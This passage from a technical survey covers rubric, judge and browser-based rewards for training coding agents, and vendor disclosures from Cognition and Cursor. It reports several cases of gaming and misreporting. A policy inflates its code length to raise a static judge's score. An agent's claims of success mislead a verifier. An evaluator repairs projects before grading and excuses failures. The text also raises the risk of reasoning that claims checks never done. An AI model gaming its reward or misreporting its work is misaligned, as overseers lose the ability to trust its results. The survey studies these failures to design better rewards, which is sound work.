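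| Han and colleagues | Problem and plan | Five qualities of the plan | Part of the reward, multiplied by the plan's effect | 52.3% → 54.9% |

### Choosing the steps to learn from

Huang and colleagues at ByteDance Seed use the judge while the agent is working. At each turn, the agent proposes three or five possible actions. The judge rates each from 0 to 4 on four equally weighted criteria: whether it follows a recommended workflow, how much useful information it will likely produce, whether it builds on what the agent already knows, and whether it avoids errors and repetition. The agent executes only the action with the highest total.

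A finished trajectory enters the training set only if its patch passes the tests. Fine-tuning then teaches the policy to imitate 500 of these trajectories. There is no reinforcement learning on the judge's score, so the policy has less opportunity to exploit the judge's mistakes.

The 36-billion-parameter starting model solved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified. Fine-tuning on trajectories filtered by tests alone raised this to 36.6%. The score reached 39.3% when the judge chose among three actions per turn, and 42.6% when it chose among five.

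In another version, the judge compared segments of five or seven turns, including the output of each command. Segments are easier to tell apart than single actions, but bad behavior can continue until the next comparison. With three candidates, five-turn segments reached 40.5% and seven-turn segments 40.2%, slightly more than the 39.3% from judging single actions.

The agent's behaviour also changed in the intended direction. With five candidates per turn, it ran tests in 87.8% of attempts, compared with 81.7% under filtering by tests alone. It made an avoidable error, such as opening a file that doesn't exist, in 27.8% of attempts, down from 32.7%.

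These results don't show how much the criteria contributed. The judge had the developers' patch, which showed which file needed changing, and it had several actions to choose from. The version filtered by tests alone had neither advantage. Huang and colleagues didn't test a judge that had the patch but not the criteria, so access to the patch may explain much of the gain.

The researchers tested whether the judge has to be a better programmer than the policy. The judge could solve 43% of the benchmark on its own, so they prepared a stronger policy that started at 48.0%. Fine-tuning with the judge raised this policy to 50.6%, while filtering by tests alone lowered it to 46.8%. They attribute the 1.2-point drop to normal fluctuation, which makes the 2.6-point gain less convincing. The judge also sees the developers' patch, which makes its task much easier than solving the issue.

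### Ranking attempts with the same test result

In *SWE-TRACE*, a model writes a separate rubric for each issue. The criteria cover which files or functions probably matter, what kind of edit to expect, and whether the agent moves coherently from finding the fault to checking the repair. A scoring model then reads the completed trajectory and returns a process score s between 0 and 1. Its training data are pairs of trajectories for the same issue, in which either one passed the tests and the other failed, or both were plausible and a judge preferred how one of them worked.

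The reward keeps passes and failures apart:

passing: reward = γ + (1 − γ) × s

failing: reward = (1 − γ) × s

The constant γ lies between 0.5 and 1. If it is 0.75, failures earn at most 0.25 and passes at least 0.75.

Although it is written as two cases, this formula is a weighted sum. Dividing both cases by γ gives R + w × s, with w = (1 − γ)/γ, and group normalisation cancels this change of scale. A γ of 0.75 is therefore equivalent to giving s a weight of 1/3, and the formula has the same strengths and weaknesses as other weighted sums.

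Suppose one of eight attempts passes with s = 0.5, one misses a single case and fails with 0.9, and six fail with 0.1. The pass gets an advantage of +2.57, the near miss +0.25 and the others −0.47. This is reasonable, because training strongly favours the success and slightly reinforces the near miss.

If the passing attempt had also failed, with s = 0.1, the near miss would get +2.65, as much as a lone success gets under the test reward. A hopeless attempt that the judge wrongly scored as a near miss would also get +2.65.

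The experiments started from models already fine-tuned on agent trajectories. For the 30-billion-parameter model, training with tests alone raised the success rate from 59.2% to 61.1%, and training with both tests and the process score raised it to 63.5%. The 4-billion-parameter model started at 37.8%. Training with tests alone lowered its success rate to 36.2%, while training with both raised it to 38.9%.

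### Grading how the agent tests its work

Peng and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and two universities, mainly grade whether the agent checks its own fix. Their judge gives seven scores from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. The quality of the fix counts for 15%. The other 85% covers the tests, scripts and checks that the agent wrote or ran, with the largest weight on whether its tests are relevant to the issue.

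The judge uses the developers' patch and the names of the official tests to assess whether the agent's own tests address the issue, cover enough of it and can distinguish correct code from incorrect code. Its instructions forbid it to require the agent's edit to match the developers', or to penalise the agent for not running tests it couldn't see.

Under another rule, the judge deducts points for a bad response to an error, not for the error itself. Exploring a repository produces many harmless error messages, and a judge that counted them would penalize ordinary work. In attempt B, the agent would lose few points for the mistyped edit because it corrected the mistake, but more for submitting after an unexplained test failure. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, give low marks to actions likely to cause an execution error.

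Training with the process reward raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 61.4% to 69.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Most of this gain doesn't depend on the rubric, because reinforcement learning with the test reward reached 69.1%. The remaining 0.6 points amount to three tasks out of 500, too few to establish that the rubric helped.

The test-only method was also unusually strong. It generated up to 16 attempts per task and tried to assemble a group of eight with between three and five successes. Test scores already differ within such a group, so the rubric had less to add than it would have with ordinary GRPO, where a process score can break ties in groups whose attempts all pass or all fail.

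During training with the rubric, the judge's average score rose to 0.76 as the success rate increased. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent learned to check its work as well as to solve more tasks. But the judge supplied the reward, so its score could also have risen because the agent learned to merely look careful.

The official tests can't settle this either. If a process reward replaces lucky fixes with sound ones that pass the same tests, the benchmark score stays the same. Measuring that improvement would require extra tests or a review by maintainers, like METR's, and none of the four projects reports either.

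### Does the reasoning help anyone?

A plan can read well and still be useless. Han and colleagues address this by splitting the work between two models. The planner, which is the policy, writes its reasoning as a plan. The executor, which training doesn't change, reads the problem and the plan and writes the program.

The reward model gives the plan a score q between 0 and 1 based on five qualities, including understanding of the task and coherence of the steps. It was trained on 6,000 groups of coding and mathematics examples. Each group has a good piece of reasoning and several copies, each with a deliberate flaw such as a missing edge case or the wrong algorithm.

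The executor then attempts the problem three times with the plan and three times without it. The difference between the two success rates is called the uplift, u, and

reward = 0.5 × R + 0.5 × q × u

Suppose the plan scores 0.8, and the executor succeeds every time with it but only once in three attempts without it. The uplift is 0.67, so a passing program gets a reward of 0.77. If the executor also succeeds every time without the plan, the uplift is zero and the reward is 0.5, whatever the plan's score.

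The formula therefore removes credit for reasoning that accompanied a success without contributing to it. It treats a near miss and a hopeless plan the same if the executor never succeeds with either, because the uplift is zero for both. When a plan does harm, the formula penalizes it more the higher its score. With an uplift of −0.67, a plan that scores 0.8 loses 0.27, while one that scores 0.2 loses only 0.07.

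The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over the four programming benchmarks.

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.5% |
| Tests | 52.3% |
| Tests + plan score | 51.6% |
| Plan score × uplift | 52.7% |
| Tests + plan score × uplift | 54.9% |

Adding the plan score without the uplift gave no improvement over tests alone. This supports the suspicion that a judge can reward reasoning that is plausible but unhelpful. However, the table doesn't include the tests plus the uplift without the plan score, so the whole gain might come from measuring what the executor does rather than from the rubric.

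More executor attempts per comparison should measure the uplift more accurately, but they did not consistently raise success, which averaged 53.8% with one attempt, 54.9% with three and 53.2% with five. Han and colleagues suggest that averaging over more attempts can cancel small effects that would otherwise have guided training. The differences could also come from random variation between training runs, which would make the smaller gaps in the table unreliable. The main comparison is more reliable because the full reward beat tests alone by 2.0 to 2.6 points for three different models, with results averaged over three runs.

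The method would take a lot of compute on repository tasks. Each measurement requires the executor to make several complete attempts, and each attempt can involve dozens of turns rather than one short program.

### Predicting the result of an unfinished attempt

If a score could show early that an attempt was going wrong, a system could stop it and save the remaining turns. *Before the Rollout Ends* (September 2026) is about predicting the final reward from an unfinished trajectory.

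*SWE-TRACE* uses its process score for a similar purpose after training. The policy proposes several actions, the scoring model rates the trajectory so far with each one added, and the agent executes only the best-rated action. This raised the 30-billion-parameter model's success rate from 63.5% to 71.2%. Running complete attempts in parallel reached 69.9% but needed about three times as many executions in the repository, 392 per issue instead of 128. The 4-billion-parameter model gained only 1.8 points from the step-by-step method.

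Peng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict, before each of the agent's turns, whether the attempt would succeed. The training data came from 20 earlier reinforcement learning experiments, so training required no new rollouts. Using the model's predictions to choose among six finished attempts raised the success rate from 69.7% to 73.0%. Perfect selection would have reached 82.4%, so the improvement was 26% of the possible gain.

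They also used hindsight estimates to learn from failures. A language model that knew the outcome read each failed trajectory and estimated the chance of success after each important step. Fine-tuning used only the actions that raised the estimate. For example, if the estimate rose from 0.3 to 0.6 when the agent found the right function, then fell to 0.1 after a bad edit, fine-tuning would use the first action but not the edit. Adding about 32,000 such examples to 32,000 successful trajectories raised the fine-tuned model's score from 59.3% to 61.2%. This also doubled the number of examples, so the extra data may explain part of the improvement.

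None of these experiments uses an early prediction as the reward in reinforcement learning. If training stopped every attempt with a low prediction, it would also cut off attempts that would have recovered from a bad start, and the policy would get fewer chances to learn how to recover.

### Diligence, convention and length

The most obvious risk of a process rubric is that it rewards agents for looking diligent. Under Peng and colleagues' weights, an agent with a wrong fix but perfect marks for checking would score 0.85, while one with a perfect fix but no marks for checking would score 0.15. An agent could seek the marks for checking by writing many tests that can't fail. The judge offers some defence because it must cite commands and outputs and assess whether each test could expose a wrong fix. But it marks by reading the trajectory and doesn't run the agent's tests on right and wrong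 patches, which EXECCRITIC does.

Huang and colleagues measured testing behaviour by searching trajectories for keywords. The searches show that the agent created or ran more tests, but not that the tests were useful. The higher success rate is better evidence of that, although it may be partly due to the developers' patch.

Rubrics can also state when checking should stop. In *ARBOR* (2026), a method for training search agents, the rules for writing rubrics assign low scores to agents that keep searching after they have enough evidence, but also warn against rewarding agents that stop too soon. A coding rubric could similarly give no credit for rerunning a test when nothing has changed.

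A judge may also penalise a valid method because it is unusual. Huang and colleagues recommend a workflow that begins with running the existing tests and includes a script that reproduces the bug. An experienced programmer might instead read `set_shard()`, notice the missing line and add it. *SWE-TRACE* specifies which files and functions the agent should change, so, like rubrics for patches, it can penalise a correct repair elsewhere.

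When every attempt passes, group normalisation can turn a small loss of points into a strong training signal against a correct solution. None of the projects measured how often valid but unconventional attempts lose points.

The evidence on length is more reassuring. Adding the process score in *SWE-TRACE* reduced the text generated per issue by about 10% for both models. In the main experiment by Huang and colleagues, the average length of an attempt fell from 35.2 to 32.0 turns with five candidates. Han and colleagues found that plans averaged 136 tokens late in training with their full reward, compared with 166 after training with tests alone.

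The coding rubrics explicitly discouraged waste, so these results don't rule out a preference for length in other judges. Counting turns can also be misleading. The judge used by Huang and colleagues preferred that the agent read the first 400 lines of a file rather than the first 200, which can save a turn while adding text to the trajectory.

### Should the judge read the agent's reasoning?

Peng and colleagues' judge receives each command, the agent's reasoning before it, and a shortened version of the output. The reasoning can explain an otherwise ambiguous action. In attempt B, the commands show that the agent submitted after a test failure, but not whether it had a good reason to ignore the failure. Reasoning can also show that the agent was lucky, as when GPT-5.2 recalled the name `edit_only` from Django's release notes.

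But once this text affects the reward, training encourages the policy to write whatever the judge scores highly. The policy could claim to have considered an edge case it never examined, or omit that it was guessing. If it loses reward for relying on memory, it could keep doing so and stop mentioning it. The reasoning would then be less useful to people trying to find out how the policy reached its answer.

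Earlier examples make this concern realistic. In Jain and colleagues' study, an agent's own claims of success seem to have misled the verifier. When Fan and colleagues trained a policy with an ungated reasoning score, the score rose but the policy's coding did not improve.

OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders do not see the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) during reinforcement learning. *RuACT* (2026), a rubric method for non-coding tasks, also hides the reasoning from its judge, which grades only the final answer.

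Hiding the reasoning from the judge removes the direct reward for making it sound good. The agent can still influence the judge by putting persuasive claims in code comments or having its scripts print them. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't guarantee that it is honest, because training on the test result alone can change how the model reasons.

The uplift measured by Han and colleagues offers a different safeguard, because a plan that scores well with the reward model but doesn't help the executor earns no extra reward. This protects the plan's usefulness but not its honesty, since a plan can help another model write a correct program without revealing why the planner chose it.

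For a repository task, a judge can check much of the agent's process without seeing its reasoning. The commands and outputs show whether the agent reproduced the bug, whether its test failed before the edit and passed afterwards, and whether it submitted despite a failure. A judge that sees only this record would probably misread some sensible decisions. None of the four projects trained the same policy with and without the reasoning visible to the judge, so the effect of hiding it is unknown.

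## How are web pages and whole applications rewarded?

A test can check whether the bugs in the earlier sections are fixed, for example by confirming that a dataset has nine rows. But for much of what people ask coding models to make, someone has to look at the result or use it to judge its quality. A web page can load without an error and still have unreadable text or a button that does nothing.

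*PrismaCoder* (Sun, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to reproduce a simple company page from a screenshot. The original has three teal product buttons, three purple service buttons and a dark footer. The model's code contains all of these, with the right colours and copyright text. But in the browser, the footer overlaps the services and cuts off the third button.

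A judge that gave one overall score flagged the misplaced footer but still awarded the page 78 out of 100, a higher score than about 79% of all samples received. *PrismaCoder* scores the code and the picture with separate rubrics. The page met all five code criteria, so its code score was 1. The next table shows the picture criteria, shortened.

| Criterion | Weight | Met |
|---|---|---|
| The sections run in order from the heading down to the footer | 1.0 | No |
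| The content is centred, with no sideways scrolling | 0.8 | Yes |
| The buttons are stacked and have rounded corners | 0.9 | No |
| The footer is a full-width bar at the bottom | 0.9 | No |
| All six buttons are fully visible | 0.8 | No |

The page earns 0.8 of 4.4 points, or 0.18. Three of the four failures come from the misplaced footer, so those criteria overlap, which can also happen in rubrics for patches. If a single criterion with a weight of 1 replaced those three, the score would be 0.30.

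### Separate scores for the code and the picture

In training, a rollout that doesn't run or render gets 0. This works like a test gate, but a much weaker one, since a page full of mistakes can still render. The other rollouts get a weighted average. When the model writes a page from a text description, the code score counts 0.4 and the picture score 0.6. When it reproduces a page from a screenshot, the code counts 0.2, the picture 0.5 and an overall judgment 0.3, because criteria written in advance miss some mismatches. With these weights, the page with the misplaced footer would earn

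0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.78 = 0.52

Nearly half of that comes from the overall judgment, the kind of score that the example shows to be too lenient.

Sun and colleagues trained on Python plots, web pages and SVG drawings. For each format they took 20,000 instructions, had the policy attempt each one five times, and kept the 5,000 whose scores varied most. This selection avoids groups in which all attempts score about the same. It may also favour instructions with unreliable rubrics, because a judge's mistakes also make scores vary.

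One full training run needed about 808,000 calls to the judge, too many to repeat just to compare rubrics with overall scores. In a smaller experiment on Python plots, the rubric reward did 6.91 points better than the overall-score reward on ChartMimic, a benchmark of reproducing charts. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on two equal-sized sets of examples, one chosen by rubric and one by overall score. The rubric's set led to better results on every benchmark, by as much as 24 points for one charting language but by less than a point on Design2Code, where the task is to rebuild web pages from screenshots.

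Reinforcement learning with the rubric reward improved web pages. On one benchmark's HTML tasks, the visual score of Gemma-4-31B rose from 46.6 to 55.6 after fine-tuning and to 64.5 after reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 assigned these scores, while the Gemini model supplied the reward. GPT-5.5 gave similar visual scores, but its score for doing what the task asked fell slightly after reinforcement learning, from 77.8 to 75.4.

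The researchers also report that judges agree with people far better when they use the rubrics. On 100 samples, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, rose from 0.30–0.51 to 0.86–0.92. However, the people in the rubric condition also used the rubric, and two raters who answer the same yes-or-no questions will tend to agree even if the questions omit something that matters to users.

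### Right about models, wrong about pages

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, Alibaba, 2026) compares a rubric judge with human ratings on 671 web tasks and eight models. Each task has a checklist, with an average of 25.9 items in six dimensions: function (37.7% of items), content (19.0%), visual quality (13.3%), layout (12.9%), user experience (9.3%) and technical quality (7.2%). The judge is static, meaning that nobody operates the page. It receives the source code, any browser errors, and screenshots of the opening view, the full page and, where there is hidden content, the page with that content expanded. It then scores each item from 0 to 10.

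The judge ranked the eight models much as people did. The Spearman rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.81 with Qwen3.7-Plus as the judge and 0.91 with Qwen3.6-Max. The reported Kendall's tau values imply that, of the 28 possible pairs of models, Qwen3.7-Plus ordered only four differently from people and Qwen3.6-Max only three. Stricter instructions lowered the scores but didn't change the ranking.

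Yet the same judges agreed with people on only 40–41% and 34–36% of 15,698 individual comparisons. If every comparison had a winner, tossing a coin would do better. Ties are the likely explanation, although the team doesn't state how it counted them. People may often find two pages equally good, while a judge that averages some 26 scores will seldom give two pages exactly the same total. An invented set of 100 comparisons between models A and B shows the effect:

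| People's verdict | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| A is better (40) | 27 | 13 |
| B is better (20) | 9 | 11 |
| Tie (40) | 22 | 18 |

The judge agrees with people in 38 cases. But it prefers A 58 times and B 42 times, so it ranks A above B, as people do. Over hundreds of tasks, even a slight tendency to prefer the better model produces the right ranking.

The two measures can also favour different judges. Qwen3.6-Max was better at ranking the models but worse at individual comparisons, though its lead in ranking amounts to a single pair of models.

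Other studies have found similar gaps. In *WebDevJudge* (2025), the best judge agreed with experts on 70.34% of web page comparisons, and ties were especially difficult. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on a general task. Scores from 36 of them correlated strongly with human scores, but only 27 of those also passed a stricter test of agreement on individual items.

The overall ranking matters when choosing the best of eight models, but a training reward depends more on individual comparisons, because a group-relative advantage compares a few attempts at one task. Those attempts come from the same policy, so they probably differ less than pages by eight models, which makes them harder to judge. Training averages over thousands of groups, so random mistakes partly cancel out, but mistakes that always favour the same feature don't. An agreement rate counts both kinds of mistake the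 same way.

### Code that kept growing

The Qwen team found a mistake of the second kind when it used static judges as rewards. The policy raised its scores by writing longer and longer CSS and JavaScript, the code that controls a page's appearance and behaviour.

The judge's instructions suggest how this could happen. Under them, dynamic behaviour can be verified only from the code, since a screenshot can't show what a click does. The judge could therefore count forty lines of menu code as evidence of a menu, even if the menu never opens. The judge is also told to look for missing connections and wrong names, but finding these by reading code is the same difficult task that learned verifiers face with patches.

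The team's remedy is an interactive judge, which works in four steps:

1. **Prepare.** A browser loads the page. The system extracts a list of its elements, its current state and the keys it responds to, and draws up a checklist of critical requirements and details.
2. **Plan.** A model writes the complete list of user actions in one go, choosing from operations such as clicking, scrolling, hovering, filling in a form and pressing a key.
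3. **Execute.** Playwright, a program that controls a browser, performs the actions. After each one it records a screenshot, any changes to the page's structure and any error messages.
4. **Grade.** A judge model receives frames from the recording, the source code and the checklist, and scores the page.

Suppose a booking form must reject an invalid email address. The plan might be to type "anna" in the email field, click "Book", correct the address and click again. If the form accepts "anna", the recording shows the error even if the validation code looks thorough.

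An agent that chose each action after seeing the result of the last one would act more like a real user. The team rejected this option because it costs more and one early mistake can spoil every later step. But a fixed plan can't react, so if the first click opens an unexpected dialog, the remaining clicks may miss their targets and a working page may lose points.

The choice of actions affects the result. When the team also gave the planner the checklist, two models' Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses, rose by about 15 points even though their pages hadn't changed. Scoring the same recordings again moved a model's rating by up to 26 points. These ratings average over 300 tasks, so the score of a single page, which is what training uses, must vary considerably more.

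In reinforcement learning, the interactive judge led to higher test scores than two static judges, and code length stayed stable. The paper shows this only as curves and doesn't explain what produced the test scores. If the interactive judge produced them, the comparison is biased in its favour. The interactive judge also reads the source code, so long code could in principle raise its scores too.

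The team also used the judge to select fine-tuning data. An intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus made four attempts at each task, the judge selected the best, and the team fine-tuned the model on the selected pages. Its score on a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. On QwenWebBench, an automated benchmark, it rose from 1,509 to 1,545 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 55% of comparisons with the earlier version. The human score is stronger evidence because the team also uses the interactive judge to score QwenWebBench. But the team did not fine-tune a control model on randomly chosen pages, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the judge's choices.

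Both benchmarks are internal, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. The only public result is that Qwen3.7-Max, whose training included the interactive judge, ranked fourth on the Code Arena leaderboard at its release. Many other things went into that model, so its ranking can't be attributed to the judge alone.

### How much should working buttons count?

Cognition, which develops coding agents, has also described a grader that operates a browser, and several research projects combine browser checks with a judge of appearance. *WebVibe* (2026) uses

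reward = render × (0.5 × function + 0.5 × appearance)

Render is 1 if the page is complete, loads without errors and shows visible content, and 0 otherwise. Function is the share of automatic checks on navigation and controls that the page passes. Appearance is a judge's rating of how closely the page resembles the reference in each of several states, such as before and after a menu opens. A state the browser can't reach scores 0, so a menu that doesn't open lowers both Function and Appearance.

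*CogEvol* (2026), a system for making interactive learning pages, bases 0.4 of its reward on a judge of visual quality, 0.3 on a judge of content and 0.3 on a browser test that operates the controls. A beautiful and accurate page could therefore earn 0.7 even if none of its controls worked. In *WebVibe*, the same page would earn at most 0.125 if only one of four states were reachable without a click. Both scores can be reasonable, depending on the page's purpose, because a lesson with a broken slider may still teach something, while a shop whose buttons don't work is useless.

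*Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores each step of using a page instead of the page as a whole. A stable and readable picture counts for 40% of the score, a clear response from the application for 25%, correct delivery of the action to its target for 25%, and progress in the task for 10%. The low weight on progress makes sense for games, where a program that clearly rejects an illegal move is working even though the player makes no progress.

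### Users as judges

Users of a coding assistant judge its work implicitly when they accept it, complain or ask again. The Qwen team collected 125,528 conversations between engineers at the company and an assistant. A language model labelled 535,737 rounds, each made up of a user's message and the assistant's response. After the opening requests, 76.6% of the users' messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Reporting an error from code the assistant had just written counts as negative, while moving on to a new task without comment counts as neutral.

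The team trained on these labels directly instead of building a reward model from them, because it expected a policy to exploit such a model's mistakes. Training makes responses that drew approval more likely than they were in the starting model, and responses that drew complaints less likely. The model also learns to imitate neutral responses, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

On SWE-bench Verified, this method reached 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for fine-tuning that treated all rounds alike. On Aone-bench, another internal benchmark, it reached 28.1%, compared with 14.8%. A response that drew a complaint about one mistake can still contain a lot of useful work, and simply leaving out the responses that drew complaints lowered the model's average on three SWE-bench benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%.

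### Judging a whole codebase

The largest tasks ask for a complete project from a written specification. A full test suite could need hundreds of tests, and the specification leaves the internal design open, so tests written for one design may not fit another. The Qwen team therefore has an agent evaluate the finished project. The agent turns the specification into a checklist, writes and runs its own tests, and gives a pass rate for the checklist and an overall score.

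To check the evaluator, the team used 104 tasks based on existing repositories whose original tests were available. It collected up to four versions of each project and measured how often the evaluator gave its highest score to the version that did best on those tests. The instructions needed several revisions:

- At first the evaluator often just read the code, so the team required it to run tests. It then picked the best version 57.9% of the time.
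- Its tests covered single functions and missed projects that didn't start at all. With a requirement to test the whole program, the figure rose to 63.9%.
- It sometimes repaired the project before grading it, ran the project's own tests instead of writing new ones, or made excuses for failures. Rules against this improved its rankings overall, although the figure slipped to 62.4%.
- It read too much of the code and lost track of what mattered. Limiting its reading raised the figure to 67.4%.
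- A longer list of prohibitions lowered it to 59.6%.

The fourth version picked the best project more often than the first, but its wrong picks fell further below the best project. The average gap between the best available project and the chosen one was 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the first version's 0.086.

The evaluator that is best at ranking versions of a project isn't always best at filtering out weak projects. With the same instructions, Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best version 67.3% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 54.5%. But the projects that DeepSeek scored 8 or higher did slightly better on the original tests, averaging 0.611 compared with 0.595 for Qwen's. Both averages are low for projects that the evaluators rated as good overall.

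The team then tested whether the evaluator could choose better training data. A stronger model produced 19,050 projects that passed basic checks, and the same model, acting as evaluator, selected those with a score of at least 8. The team fine-tuned Qwen 3.6 Turbo separately on the selected projects, an equal number chosen at random, and all 19,050. Qwen scored 11.41 before training, and the table shows its scores during training. For the two smaller sets, the third figure comes from step 426, when training ended.

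| Training data | Projects | 150 steps | 300 steps | 450 steps | 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 9,139 | 20.29 | 21.22 | 21.61 | – |
| Evaluator's choice | 9,139 | 19.58 | 22.43 | 23.52 | – |
| All projects | 19,050 | 20.78 | 23.14 | 21.15 | 24.75 |

With training sets of equal size, the model trained on the evaluator's selection finished 1.91 points ahead. The comparison is fair, but the gain is small next to the changes within a single run. The model trained on all the projects lost 2 points between steps 300 and 450 and then gained 3.6. That model finished with the highest score, so doubling the data improved the result more than selecting it did, though training took longer.

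The team hasn't reported using the evaluator as a reward in reinforcement learning. The best evaluator model, Claude Opus 4.7, had a Kendall's tau of 0.58 against the original tests, so it ordered about 79% of pairs of projects correctly if it never gave equal scores. The team chose those projects because their test results differed widely, which probably made them easier to order.

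## What have developers of coding models disclosed about their rewards?

Companies that sell coding agents usually train much larger models than those in most of the experiments above. Their announcements tend to name the scores that go into the reward but not the weight of each.

### Three graders for SWE-1.5

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released SWE-1.5 in October 2025. The company started from an open model that it doesn't name and trained it by reinforcement learning in the same agent software that customers use in Windsurf, its code editor.

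Teo, Jha and colleagues argue in *Introducing SWE-1.5* that a model rewarded only for passing tests has no incentive to write good code, and that the result is verbose code with too much error handling. Their training tasks, designed with senior engineers and open-source maintainers, therefore have three kinds of grader. Tests check correctness, rubrics cover the quality of the code and the approach, and an agent tries out the finished feature in a browser. Many tasks use all three. For a task to add a booking form, for example, tests could check the function that validates email addresses, a rubric could penalize needless error handling, and the browser agent could try to make a booking.

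Teo and colleagues don't explain how they combine the three results into one reward, so it is unclear whether a patch that fails the tests can still earn credit from the other two graders.

They describe a step called reward hardening, in which human experts look for ways to get around the graders. For example, a test for `find_user` might store Alice and Bob but search only for Alice. An expert could submit a function that ignores the database and always returns Alice's record. The function would pass, but adding a search for Bob would make it fail.

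Teo and colleagues report that several rounds of hardening exposed many gaps in the tests and significantly reduced false positives (wrong solutions that the graders accept). They give no figures and say the method needs more research. They don't say what hardening revealed in the rubrics or the browser agent, or whether the stricter tests wrongly rejected more solutions.

The announcement has no comparison with test-only training either. SWE-1.5 scored close to the best models of the time on SWE-bench Pro, but that benchmark grades with tests, so the score can't show whether the rubrics improved the code. The company says it trained SWE-1.5 on these tasks at a relatively small scale and expected stronger effects on code quality in later models. It also relied heavily on its own engineers' experience with the model, which it says allowed tuning that general-purpose reward functions could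 not provide.

### A model that checked too much

For the next model, SWE-1.6, Cognition started from the same pre-trained model as before but made about a hundred times more computation available. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that SWE-1.6 scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later judged many of that benchmark's tasks to be broken.

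They also list habits that they attribute to large-scale reinforcement learning. The model overthought simple problems, reasoned in loops, verified its own work excessively, took many turns, and ran tools one after another when it could have run them in parallel. Some of these habits are useful in moderation, but a rubric that mainly rewards checking, like the one Peng and colleagues used, could make the excessive verification worse.

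A reward based only on the final patch can also miss habits that annoy users. The preview model learned to search code with terminal commands instead of the search tools it had been given, because commands are more flexible and solved tasks faster. But Windsurf users had to approve each command by hand, about every 10 to 20 seconds during a long task.

Cognition then repeated the post-training from the beginning with an added penalty for unnecessarily long trajectories. *Introducing SWE 1.6* (Choudhury, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) compares training with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the number of turns stayed flat during training, while the share of tasks solved remained similar. The finished model matched the preview on benchmarks, looped far less and made more parallel tool calls.

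This is an ablation, but the company shows it only as a chart and doesn't give the penalty's formula or weight. Choudhury and colleagues call the penalty one contributing factor, so it may not explain all of the improvement. They also don't say what change in training made the model rely less on the terminal. The company doesn't say in either SWE-1.6 post whether the three graders from SWE-1.5 were still in use.

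### SWE-1.7, SWE-2 and SWE-2.1

Cognition's later models started from Moonshot AI's open Kimi models, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. This lets readers compare each model with its base, although the difference reflects all of Cognition's training, not just the choice of reward.

*SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cognition applied its principles of good software engineering first to evaluation, in its FrontierCode benchmark, and then to training. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes grading with tests, rubrics and other verifiers. The SWE-1.7 model gained 12.2 points over its base model on FrontierCode, compared with 8.8 on Terminal-Bench and 4.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual. A larger gain on FrontierCode would be expected if training and the benchmark reflect the same principles of good code, but the base model also had more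 room to improve there.

The pattern did not recur with SWE-2, released in September 2026. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the model scored 5.8 points higher than its base model, Kimi K3, on both FrontierCode and the newest Terminal-Bench. The main addition was an algorithm that trains every reasoning-effort level in a single run. Users who choose low effort accept a somewhat lower chance of success for a quicker answer, so the model has to learn a different trade-off between length and success for each level.

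SWE-2.1 followed in November and scored 41.3 on a newer version of FrontierCode, compared with 24.1 for SWE-2. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) attributes much of the gain in coding to training that targeted general intelligence and long workflows, so the gain is weak evidence for any particular way of grading code.

### Turning a global measure into a reward

Cognition has also described part of the reward for SWE-check, a smaller model that looks for bugs in code. Cognition says its technique, reward linearization, translates a global metric into a reward for each sample. This is necessary because many measures of a bug detector are ratios over a whole set of cases, which can't be computed from a single rollout.

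The F1 score is a common example, though the company may have used a different measure. It is

F1 = 2T / (T + F + B)

where T is the number of real bugs found, F the number of false alarms and B the number of real bugs in the set. If a model finds 60 of 100 bugs and raises 20 false alarms, F1 is 120/180, or 0.67. Near that point, each extra bug found raises F1 by about 0.0074, and each extra false alarm lowers it by about 0.0037. A linear reward could therefore give 2 points for a real bug and take away 1 for a false alarm. As the detector changes, these values change too, so the reward would need occasional recalculation.

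Applied Compute, which trained SWE-check with Cognition, adds that the reward penalized slowness. The two companies set the size of the penalties using data on when their own users gave up waiting. Developers rarely disclose how they set the size of a penalty.

### Cursor's rewards for style and brevity

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, published the most detailed of these accounts in March 2026. It built its model Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5 further on a large dataset of mostly code, then using reinforcement learning on tasks that imitate real sessions in the editor.

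Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward based on correctness, succinctness and adherence to software engineering principles. Cursor also rewards coding style and communication, and penalizes poor use of tools, such as creating a to-do list and leaving its items unfinished. The main text mentions verifiers that receive the final state of the codebase, but it doesn't specify whether they run tests to decide correctness, or what measures style, which could be a linter, a rubric or a trained reward model.

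It does give the formula for the length penalty:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted combination of the tokens the model generates for thinking, tool calls and its final message, the tokens in the tools' output, and the numbers of tool calls and turns. The constants k and q set the shape of the curve. The next table shows the penalty for the invented settings k = 1 and q = 0.5. The last column gives the slope of the curve, which is how fast the penalty grows as x increases.

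| x | Penalty | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 99 | 18 | 0.10 |

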